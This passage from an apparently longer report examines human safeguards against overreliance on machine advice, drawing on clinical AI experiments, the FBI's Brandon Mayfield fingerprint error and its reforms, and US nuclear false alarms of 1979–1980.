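In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. The timers did not significantly increase overreliance on concurrent advice. However, people kept hurrying after the timers were switched off, which may have hidden an effect. If staff do the same, they may keep checking less even after a busy period ends.

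### Why the first answer tends to win

Time pressure may make people stick more closely to the first answer they see or form. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe two earlier experiments that fit this idea. In one, people saw a machine's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people judged first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the machine's advice. Time pressure would then make people rely too much on advice shown at the start, but too little on advice shown after they have made their own judgment. Swaroop's results fit only partly, since the people who judged first followed slightly more bad advice with timers than without.

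Mastrianni and colleagues tested late recommendations on 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians trained in trauma care. The clinicians watched simulated cases of injured children while a timer counted down, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a recommendation appeared after a voice had read out all the information. These recommendations were right three quarters of the time.

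In 134 of these 408 decisions, about a third, the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When clinicians waited for it, they seldom changed their answers. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers when the recommendation was right, and abandoned 2 of 31 right answers when it was wrong. Wrong recommendations were evidently unlikely to mislead them, but they also missed most of the benefit of right ones.

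The clinicians were still right more often with the AI's display and recommendation than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80). No group saw the recommendation at the start, so the experiment can't show whether the late timing helped or hurt. In a real emergency, designers may not be able to choose the timing, because the system receives most of the information at the same time as the medical team. Clinicians would then often judge first, even if nobody had designed the procedure that way.

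*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which the deadline limited the time for independent work. The researchers gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Some could use a chatbot only in the first third of the session, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

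With 10 minutes in total, people given late access to the chatbot scored 1.86 on their essays, compared with 3.80 for those given early access. The late-access group also scored below people with no chatbot (2.75), though that difference was not significant. With 30 minutes, the late-access group scored higher than the early-access group (5.77 versus 4.51), but this difference was also not significant by itself. The evidence that the effect of timing depends on the deadline is much stronger than the evidence that late access is better when there is plenty of time.

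The chatbot had all the documents, and the researchers found no case where it misrepresented them in their tests. The experiment therefore measures what people lose when good help is delayed, and does not test whether working first protects them from bad help. Designers who want people to work independently first have to give them enough time to form a judgment. People with late access had less than seven minutes alone with seven documents, which was evidently too short.

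### Caseloads

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. Small delays add up over a day. The extra 14 seconds per case in Swaroop's judge-first group would come to almost 12 minutes over 50 cases. In the physician trial described earlier, judging first took 92 seconds longer per case among physicians who followed the instructions, or about half an hour over 20 patients. If an employer requires the procedure without scheduling time for it, staff have to take the time from patients, breaks or the procedure itself.

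AI can also free the time that a safeguard needs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. A screening programme could use part of the time saved for independent judgments, although programmes usually buy the software to reduce workload.

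### When the machine is almost always right

A more accurate machine gives its supervisor less practice at noticing failures and less reason to look for them. If a person supervises 50 cases a day and the machine is right 99% of the time, an error appears on average every two working days. The table extends this example and adds the checking time per machine error, at 30 seconds a case.

| Machine's accuracy | Average frequency of errors | Checking time per error |
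|---|---|---|
| 90% | Five a day | 5 minutes |
| 99% | One every 2 working days | 50 minutes |
| 99.9% | One every 20 working days | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 99.99% | One every 200 working days | 83 hours |

The supervisor notices fewer errors than the machine makes. Someone who accepts 60% of wrong recommendations would notice one error every working week at 99% accuracy, and one every ten working weeks at 99.9%. They would have little experience of the machine's failures, and no quick way to tell if its accuracy had dropped after a software update.

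The more accurate machine still lets through fewer errors overall. If a machine is 99% accurate and its supervisor catches 40% of its errors, six errors get through in 1,000 cases, compared with one for a 99.9% accurate machine with no effective supervisor. But an institution that relies on the supervisor to catch a sudden deterioration, or the one error that would be catastrophic, is relying on a skill the supervisor has rarely had to use because the machine is so accurate.

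People do miss problems when a machine fails to flag them. In a 2023 study by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with what they believed were different AI products. The supposed AI called four lung cancers normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it. Bernstein and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which readers using detection software found 21% of the cancers that the software had missed, while readers without it found 46%.

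But half of the X-rays in the Bernstein study showed cancer, a far higher share than in screening. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next screening round. At that rate, a radiologist who screens 50 women a day would see one whose cancer is diagnosed later about once every 13 working days, and would learn of it months afterwards, if at all. Some of those cancers would not have been visible on the original image.

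In MASAI, under real screening conditions, the rate of later-discovered cancers was no worse with AI support than with standard reading (1.55 compared with 1.76 per 1,000), and radiologists found more cancers at screening. These results are reassuring about how software and readers perform together, but they don't show how often a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had missed.

Errors are usually far more frequent in experiments on safeguards. The advice was wrong or inferior in 40% of Swaroop's cases, wrong in 25% of the trauma decisions and wrong on 13% of Bernstein's X-rays. Researchers need errors to measure overreliance, but frequent errors also give participants good reason to stay alert. A safeguard that works in these experiments may work less well with a machine that fails once a month.

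### Practising on failures

Employers can give people more experience of rare automation failures by staging them in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 on people supervising a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced failures in training checked the system's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures could occur, but the training did not eliminate inadequate checking.

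Experiencing an AI's failures may protect people in a way that knowing about them does not. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. But exposure to failures can also make people distrust good advice. Swaroop and colleagues made the AI's first two recommendations correct because earlier research had found that initial errors can prejudice people against a system. Even repeated failures offer limited protection against a persuasive machine. The students who had just seen a chatbot argue for four wrong answers mostly accepted its fifth.

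Months of correct advice after training can also weaken its effect. Planting errors in daily work would keep the experience of machine errors fresh. With a 99% accurate machine and 50 cases a day, two planted cases would raise the share of errors the supervisor sees from 1% to almost 5%, for 4% more work. They would also show how many errors the supervisor catches. A month would provide about 40 planted cases, compared with about ten real errors, some of which nobody would have noticed. The software must withdraw each planted recommendation before it can affect a patient, and if staff learn to recognise the planted cases, they will not be practising on realistic ones.

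### Following the procedure

A safeguard can also fail because people don't carry it out. In the physician trial, Everett and colleagues found that six of the 70 participants had not followed the instructions on every case, and all six were among the 43 told to judge first. Some pasted the case into the system without their own answers, and some didn't start a new conversation for each case.

If departures had been equally likely in both groups, all six would have fallen in the larger group about 5% of the time. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that judging first is harder to follow. The procedure had more steps to get wrong, and people who left out their answers may still have made the initial judgment. Still, the group's average time per case rose when the analysis excluded the six, which implies that they had been working faster than the rest of the group.

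This was a one-hour study with volunteers and no patients waiting, so people would probably depart from the instructions more often in a busy clinic. Software can make people answer first, but it can't easily make them stay to consider the advice. A third of the time, the trauma clinicians left before the recommendation arrived.

### Who answers for a mistake?

People who expect to be held accountable for disagreeing with the machine have a reason not to disagree. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by telling the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In a final session, the results were kept and the AI also drew a box around any suspicious area. The table covers the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

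| | No AI | Results kept | Results deleted | Results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up recommended for 8 healthy patients | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| No follow-up for 4 patients with cancer | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |

Deleting the results significantly reduced unnecessary follow-ups, but not missed cancers. The effect was small, at 5.5 percentage points, and the evidence for it is weak. Five radiologists each judged eight healthy patients, so the difference is about two judgments out of 40. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them for their answers in a study, which could make the effect smaller than in clinical work. The box reduced missed cancers, perhaps by leaving more attention for images without a box, but the session with the box always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

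Deleting the machine's output would leave auditors unable to find out whether people are following wrong advice. A hospital that wanted radiologists to disagree freely would do better to keep the record and protect them from blame for reasonable disagreement.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) examined formal rules about responsibility. They randomly assigned physicians to four groups, with 24 in each after exclusions. Everyone diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the AI's. One group had full responsibility for the result. Another shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third received a reminder of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed, an arrangement Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group had no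 special rule.

| Responsibility rule | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 71.7% |

Only the reminder differed significantly from the control. Making physicians fully responsible did not noticeably improve their diagnoses, which weakens the case for institutions treating a rule about who decides as a safeguard. Accuracy fell under equal responsibility, possibly because physicians left part of the work to the AI, but the drop was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), and Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

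A gain of 12.5 points from a reminder is surprisingly large for a trial of this size. The physicians who received it and those with equal responsibility changed their diagnoses at similar rates, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The reminder may have led physicians to choose more carefully which diagnoses to change, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether they became better at resisting wrong advice or at accepting right advice. The reminder appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed, so it could not catch errors they shared. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the written cases lacked real pressure and that repeated reminders might lose their effect, as other prompts do.

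Higher stakes don't reliably make people more independent either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher but tended to defer more to wrong advice, though this trend is uncertain. This may be because following the machine can feel safer to someone worried about being wrong.

### Losing the skill to judge alone

A person's independent judgment is useful only if they can still judge without the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI came into routine use, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before.

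The study compared periods before and after the introduction of AI and had no randomised control group. Changes in the patients, the doctors' workload or the choice of which patients to examine without AI could have caused some or all of the decline. The result is a reason to measure unaided skill, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline. In a randomised trial described in the same review, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a clinic that stopped using AI to preserve skill would probably find fewer adenomas.

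Even a modest loss of skill could undermine safeguards that depend on independent judgments. In the earlier example of the hybrid confirmation tree, people were right 70% of the time, the machine 80% and the tree 82.6%. If people's accuracy fell to 65%, the tree's would fall to 78.7%, below the machine's 80%.

Judging first gives people some unaided practice on every case, but that may not be enough to build skill. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people who saw the AI's explanations without recommendations learned more than people without AI. Those who received recommendations after making their own decisions showed no such gain. The participants were beginners, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging first helps experts keep their skills.

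Another option is to schedule work without AI. If a clinic with the detection rates in the randomised colonoscopy trial switched the AI off for one procedure in ten, it would find adenomas in about 1.4 fewer patients out of every 100. Doctors could instead practise on recorded procedures with known results, which would take staff time but put no patient at a disadvantage. Recordings would exercise their ability to recognise adenomas, but not their handling of the instrument.

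### Safeguards without a realistic test

Some safeguards have been tested under at least some of the pressures of real work. The warfarin block ran in two working hospitals, although its alerts were too infrequent to show how users would respond once they were used to them. Pilots used the updated confidence display in a moving simulator, where ice left them little time to respond. For judge-first procedures, the tests closest to real work are simulated emergencies and timed puzzles.

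Neither the hybrid confirmation tree nor cognitive forcing functions have been tested under realistic conditions. The tree's results come from combining judgments that people had already made, so nobody had to keep a tiebreaker available or wait for one while other cases piled up. In the nutrition experiment on forcing functions, participants had no other work waiting, and the AI made an obvious kind of error on a quarter of the meals. Reflection machines, devil's advocates and reminders about responsibility also remain untested with a full caseload and a machine that is nearly always right. A hospital that adopts any of these safeguards should treat the first months as a trial and record how long each case takes, how often staff skip the safeguard and how many planted errors they catch.

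## What happened when fingerprint examiners had to judge before seeing the suspect's print?

The FBI adopted a strict judge-first procedure after its fingerprint examiners matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to the wrong man. Examiners had to record what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print. For the riskiest conclusions, a second examiner had to repeat the work without knowing the first result. These rules make it much easier to see how a comparison changed an examiner's mind, but there is little direct evidence of how many errors they prevent.

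### From a smudge to a list of candidates

Examiners compare a crime-scene print, which is often smudged or partial, with known prints taken under controlled conditions. They look mainly for points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and count the ridges between these points. Some also use finer details such as pores, which don't reproduce reliably from one print to the next.

When the police have no suspect, an examiner can search a database of known prints. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes how the FBI's system worked. The examiner marked features on an image of the crime-scene print, and the software scored how well the known prints corresponded to them. It returned the 10 or 20 highest-scoring candidates, and the examiner compared these with the crime-scene print side by side.

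A software search of a large fingerprint file is good at finding the person who left a print, but also the other people whose prints look most like it. Suppose that one unrelated finger in 100 million resembles a particular smudged print closely enough to fool an examiner. If detectives supply a single innocent suspect, the chance that one of his ten fingers would fool the examiner is one in 10 million. The FBI's criminal file held the prints of 67.2 million people in 2011, or about 672 million fingers, so a search of the whole file would find about seven such fingers on average. Close resemblance is therefore much weaker evidence against someone the software selected for that resemblance than against someone the police found in another way.

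The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* cites an examiner who spent 14 years on a certification board and saw 25 to 30 wrong identifications. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This is consistent with searches being riskier, but we would need to know what share of all identifications came from searches to tell how much riskier they are.

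### Changing the order of the list

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's position on an AFIS candidate list affects the examiner. They inserted 160 crime-scene prints into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists included the matching print, and the researchers varied its position. Examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

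| Position of the matching print | Share of matches that examiners missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

These differences were not statistically significant. But examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top of the list. Position mattered more when they worked quickly, and they were then more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top. In a separate experiment, changing the similarity scores beside the candidates made no such difference.

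Examiners also declared 49 false matches, mostly with candidates near the top of the list. Of these, 37 came from lists on which the examiner had reported more than one match. At most one candidate could be a true match, so these may have been clicking errors. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top. On the 20-candidate lists that included the right print, examiners made four false matches, each with a candidate ranked above the right print.

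Dror and Wertheim take errors of this last kind as evidence that the order of the list biased examiners. But four errors are very few, and the researchers seem to have moved only the matching print. If so, the other candidates near the top were also the ones most similar to the crime-scene print, and that similarity could explain some of the errors.

A laboratory could shuffle the list to remove any effect of position, but examiners would lose guidance about where to spend their time. Requiring them to judge every candidate, as these examiners did, has a smaller drawback. Some laboratories let examiners stop when they find a match, so a false match near the top could prevent them from seeing the right print.

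### How Mayfield's print changed the evidence

Bombs in Madrid killed almost 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from a bag of detonators, and on 19 March the FBI matched one to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose print had come up in a database search. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), agents placed him under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The authorities released Mayfield the next day.

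The first examiner, a supervisor named Green, had marked seven features on the crime-scene print to run the search. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, and each change made the two prints agree better. Daoud's print later showed that four of those five had been right the first time.

Green eventually charted 15 points of agreement. Ten corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, but the examiners had misread the type of seven, for instance by mistaking a ridge that split for one that ended. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, because Green used Mayfield's print to interpret the crime-scene print and then treated the agreement between them as evidence that they matched.

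In a sense, Green had judged first, since he had to mark the print before he could search. But he told investigators that during a comparison he ignored his earlier marks and looked at the print afresh. No rule required him to keep his first reading or explain why he had changed it. He gave up a better answer for a worse one, like the people in the criminal-case experiments who abandoned correct verdicts after seeing wrong advice.

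The case is only partly an example of automation bias, because Green examined the software's candidate closely but misread what he saw. A panel of outside experts assembled by the FBI partly blamed the power of the computer match, while the Inspector General rejected excessive faith in the search technology as a cause. Under either view, judging the crime-scene print first could have helped, because the print the software supplied distorted Green's reading.

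### Why colleagues did not catch the error

Two colleagues who knew Green's conclusion then agreed with it. Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, did the formal verification. Wieners, the unit chief, reviewed the result informally and later said his high regard for the other two had biased him. Kenneth Moses, an independent expert appointed by the court, also agreed with the FBI.

The outside panel thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations, but the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that it had. Massey had declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, and Moses had reached the same answer without any reason to please the FBI.

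Moses's agreement suggests that loyalty to colleagues was not the whole problem. But Moses also knew the first result, so his agreement doesn't show that knowing it was harmless. He later described how his mind had shifted "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Still, the two men's prints were alike at up to ten points, which is extremely unusual, so an examiner who knew nothing of the earlier conclusions might have made the same mistake.

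The Spanish police reported on 13 April that the prints did not match, even though the FBI had told them it had found a match. FBI examiners met them eight days later, mainly to explain the FBI's position. The examiners should have asked the Spanish police for their reasons and given the prints to a new examiner.

By then the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, neither of which had any bearing on whether the ridges matched. They had not known this when they made the identification, but Wieners admitted that they might have caught the error if the suspect had lacked such connections.

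### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic researchers call the main remedy linear sequential unmasking. The examiner receives information in a fixed order, starting with the evidence itself. The FBI's version, as the Inspector General described it in 2011, worked as follows:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features on a photograph, notes any signs of distortion and decides whether the print is good enough to identify someone.
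2. The examiner then looks at the known print and compares the two ridge by ridge.
3. If the examiner now relies on a feature that was not marked in the first step, it goes on a second photograph, and the first stays as it was.
4. The examiner reaches a conclusion. In a complex case that ends in a match, the examiner must also document the physical evidence for any claim that distortion explains a difference between the prints.

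A stricter version would limit later changes as well as record them, for instance by allowing changes only to features the examiner had first marked as uncertain. The FBI did not set such limits. It urged caution in its training materials about features found during the comparison, but its rules did not require examiners to give them less weight.

A good argument against a strict limit is that a clear print can draw the examiner's attention to a real feature that is hard to see in a smudge, and a ban on changes would waste that information. Four of Green's five changes were for the worse, but investigators studied his work because it had gone wrong, so we can't infer from it how often such changes help in ordinary cases.

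Under the FBI's new rules, Green's first photograph would have conflicted with his final chart at several points, and he or a reviewer might have asked why. The procedure exposes circular reasoning, but it would not have removed the ten real similarities between the prints.

Documenting the crime-scene print first also adds work to every search. Because many searches find no match, the Inspector General had suggested letting examiners glance through the candidates before fully documenting the print. The FBI did not allow this exception. But one analysis covers the whole list of candidates, so the added work per comparison is small.

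### Blind verification

After the Mayfield case, the FBI introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion. It used this procedure when the risk of error was high, mainly when an examiner had reached a conclusion on only one crime-scene print. All matches still went through ordinary verification, in which the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion.

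A verifier can often guess the first examiner's conclusion. If the FBI had sent only matches for blind verification, every request would have revealed that the first examiner had found a match, so it also sent single prints that the first examiner had excluded or found inconclusive. A supervisor chose a verifier from a different team and supplied unmarked photographs instead of screen images from the database search, so that the verifier would not learn that the software had selected the candidate. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first result.

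The FBI's own reviewers had proposed a blind verification in every report, with decoy prints mixed in. The FBI used the check less widely because staff who tried to produce realistic decoys found it difficult and time-consuming, and managers feared disrupting casework.

An FBI study of examiners' accuracy gives some support to blind verification. Accuracy was 99.8% for identifications and 85% for exclusions. Comparing answers from examiners who had judged the same prints separately would have exposed every false match and most of the missed matches. Examiners in that study evidently seldom made the same false match, whereas four experts did so in the Mayfield case. Blind verification should therefore work well against one examiner's lapse, but less well when the prints themselves are misleading.

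The FBI did not routinely verify exclusions, even though the study found them much less accurate. That makes sense if a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed lead, but it leaves little protection against overlooking the right person.

Knowing a colleague's opinion can also make an examiner too cautious. *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability* reports that examiners were more likely to call a print unsuitable for comparison if they knew that a colleague had done so. Knowing that a colleague had called it suitable did not make them more likely to agree. A second check in which the examiner knows the first decision could therefore lead a laboratory to discard usable evidence.

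Disagreement between examiners became more normal after the reforms. Before them, examiners described a refusal to verify as extremely unusual, and Wieners had not had to settle any disputes in his unit since 2001, despite thousands of identifications. By 2011, all the examiners interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements and said they felt free to disagree. This is better evidence of independence than the FBI's statement that it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since 2004, because that statement leaves out undiscovered errors.

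When examiners disagreed, the FBI had them exchange notes and discuss the case. The Inspector General worried that one would talk the other into agreeing, and had recommended a full examination by new people. The FBI kept the discussion but required blind verification of any resulting match.

### Controlling what else the examiner knows

Dror and Kukucka later broadened the method into linear sequential unmasking–expanded, which covers all the information in a case, including evidence that has no comparison print. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert* (2025) explains how it might work in psychiatry. The examiner starts with the most objective and relevant material and reads other people's interpretations last. Someone assessing whether a defendant is fit for trial would study the defendant's behaviour and the raw records before reading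 earlier diagnoses. The examiner never sees information that is irrelevant to the question.

The Mayfield case is good evidence against two of the common beliefs the article lists, which may lead experts to feel that they don't need such rules. One is that bias affects only dishonest or incompetent people, and the other is that an expert can overcome it by effort. The Inspector General found no intentional misconduct, the examiners were highly experienced, and Wieners recognised the influence on his judgment only afterwards.

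A more practical objection is that the right order is often unclear. A psychiatric file may cover decades and mix observations with opinions on every page, so someone would have to read and sort it before the examiner could begin. The article acknowledges this limit. It uses examples to argue for the method but does not test whether the method makes assessments more accurate. Hiding a few specific items is easier. In some civil commitment cases, for instance, California's Department of State Hospitals does not tell evaluators what the prison system concluded.

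### What carries over to AI advice

Designers of AI tools could borrow the practice of recording how a person reads the evidence as well as their answer. In most of the judge-first experiments described earlier, people recorded only a verdict, a rating or a diagnosis. A radiologist could instead mark suspicious areas on a scan before seeing the software's marks, and put later additions on a separate layer. A reviewer could then see whether the software had pointed out something the radiologist missed or changed how they read an area they had already judged normal.

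The FBI's blind verification also suggests that the earlier proposal to hide both answers from tiebreakers and mix in undisputed cases can work in practice.

Other parts of the procedure are easier to apply to fingerprints than to most AI advice. An examiner can study the crime-scene print without the software's output, but a person reviewing an AI's summary of 1,000 documents can't form a first judgment without doing much of the work the AI was meant to save. A fingerprint also stays the same while examiners document it, compare it and pass it to a colleague, whereas for the trauma clinicians in the earlier experiment, the patients' condition and the information about them changed by the minute.

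People who have time to reconsider do not always do so. The FBI had more than three weeks between the Spanish report and Mayfield's arrest, but it did not ask a new examiner to look at the print.

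## Do these safeguards hold in air defence, targeting and nuclear warning?

On at least five occasions between 1979 and 1983, computer displays wrongly showed American or Soviet officers that a nuclear attack had begun, and each time the officers rejected the warning. The Americans could do so within minutes because their command posts also received data directly from satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. These cases are strong evidence for giving people information that a fault in the machine cannot corrupt, but weaker evidence that human judgment is reliable, because officers who dismissed every alarm would also have been right each time.

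### Two kinds of sensor

The US missile warning system looked for two physically different signs of an attack, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The two senators, who had investigated a series of false alarms, considered this cross-check a critical feature.

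Unlike two similar language models, a satellite and a radar share few causes of error, so an event that triggers a false alarm in one is unlikely to trigger one in the other. On 3 October 1979, a radar detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. Satellites that detect burning rocket motors would have had nothing to detect.

The second sensor takes time to report. Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, radars facing the sea a few minutes later, and the northern radars, which watch for land-based missiles, several minutes after that. Waiting for the radars brings new evidence, unlike the 30-second wait in the nutrition experiment. But a land-based missile takes only about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take much less. The October alarm woke William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning.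 According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

Two sensors also can't settle every doubt. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, notes that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missiles were real, but officers needed to know where they would land.

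Designers had made the satellites sensitive to avoid missing a launch, so the satellites also reacted to many harmless events. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America, or about one every four days. Officers held another 3,703 conferences for routine reasons. They convened only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never convened the highest-level conference, which includes the president.

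NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed the data in Colorado. The satellites and the newest sea-facing radar also sent their data directly to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Every other sensor sent its data only to NORAD, which passed its analysis on to the other posts. A fault at NORAD could therefore put a false attack on several posts' screens, but it could not change the data they received directly.

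### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack as if it were real. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and a National Security Archive headline gives the total as 1,400 missiles of all kinds. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, presumably because the scenario's writer had meant it to look real.

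Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match the attack shown on the screen. NORAD staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites showed no launches, although they and their transmission links were working normally, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference correctly dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm.

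The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a longer time, eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The two figures may measure different moments. According to the same National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, which contradicts both accounts. Even six minutes is a long time for this check, because it is a fifth of a land-based missile's flight time, and an early system for detecting launches from submarines gave only three to seven minutes' warning in total.

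Before anyone had dismissed the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records both. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which gave diplomats an account for NATO allies, mentions the fighters but not the president's aircraft. The telegram was also meant to keep allied support for new nuclear missiles in Europe, so its assurance that every command had behaved properly deserves some caution. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that he found a disturbing "complacency" about them.

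Investigators never established exactly what had gone wrong. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of testing that they could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### A failed component

The next series of alarms came from the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continually sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980 the equipment replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The first false warning, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and the second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the times below.

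| Minutes after the first false display | Events of 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 more, supposedly detected by the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen starts to show 200, then 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
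| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of an attack. NORAD's display received its information by another route, so the false numbers never appeared there. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

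Only the first of these reasons would have helped much in November 1979. The test scenario was coherent and the command posts had received it from the same source, so their screens would have matched. In June 1980 the fault was further along the path and scrambled each post's messages differently. Officers were lucky that the errors were random, because if the equipment had sent every post the same plausible number, agreement between SAC and the Pentagon would have looked like confirmation.

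The direct data did not include the northern radars. SAC received their data only through NORAD, so it could not check directly whether those radars had detected 2,020 missiles. But it could see that the satellites had detected no launches, and it could ask NORAD, whose screen happened to be unaffected by the fault.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the cause. A software change meant to catch the error did not do so immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. A contractor concluded that a single chip was at fault, which the National Security Archive says cost 46 cents, but Brown told Carter that the chip had not failed again in tests.

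### Acting before the check is complete

SAC's crews started their engines before anyone had confirmed an attack because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of one. Bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater call this a prudent step and stress that senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before a nuclear mission. The system therefore put little friction on precautions and much more on irreversible steps, as it would if designed to match friction to consequences.

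A precaution meant to end an alarm can still set off other military movements. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it was also the signal for the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for launch. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

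An adversary might also notice such movements and raise its own readiness. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

Several changes after the June alarms gave officers better evidence. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO report by Congress's auditors, describes a new display that showed NORAD what it was sending to the other posts. NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise their forces' readiness in response to computed warnings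 unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

These changes protect the officer's judgment by providing something to check the warning against. Another change added an approval step by requiring NORAD's commander to release every outgoing warning. That step was useful only because the commander could now see the message's contents and compare them with NORAD's own data. GAO later found that false alarms were continuing and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Such differences make a shared error less likely, but they can also leave officers to work out which display is right.

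### How much does a silent sensor prove?

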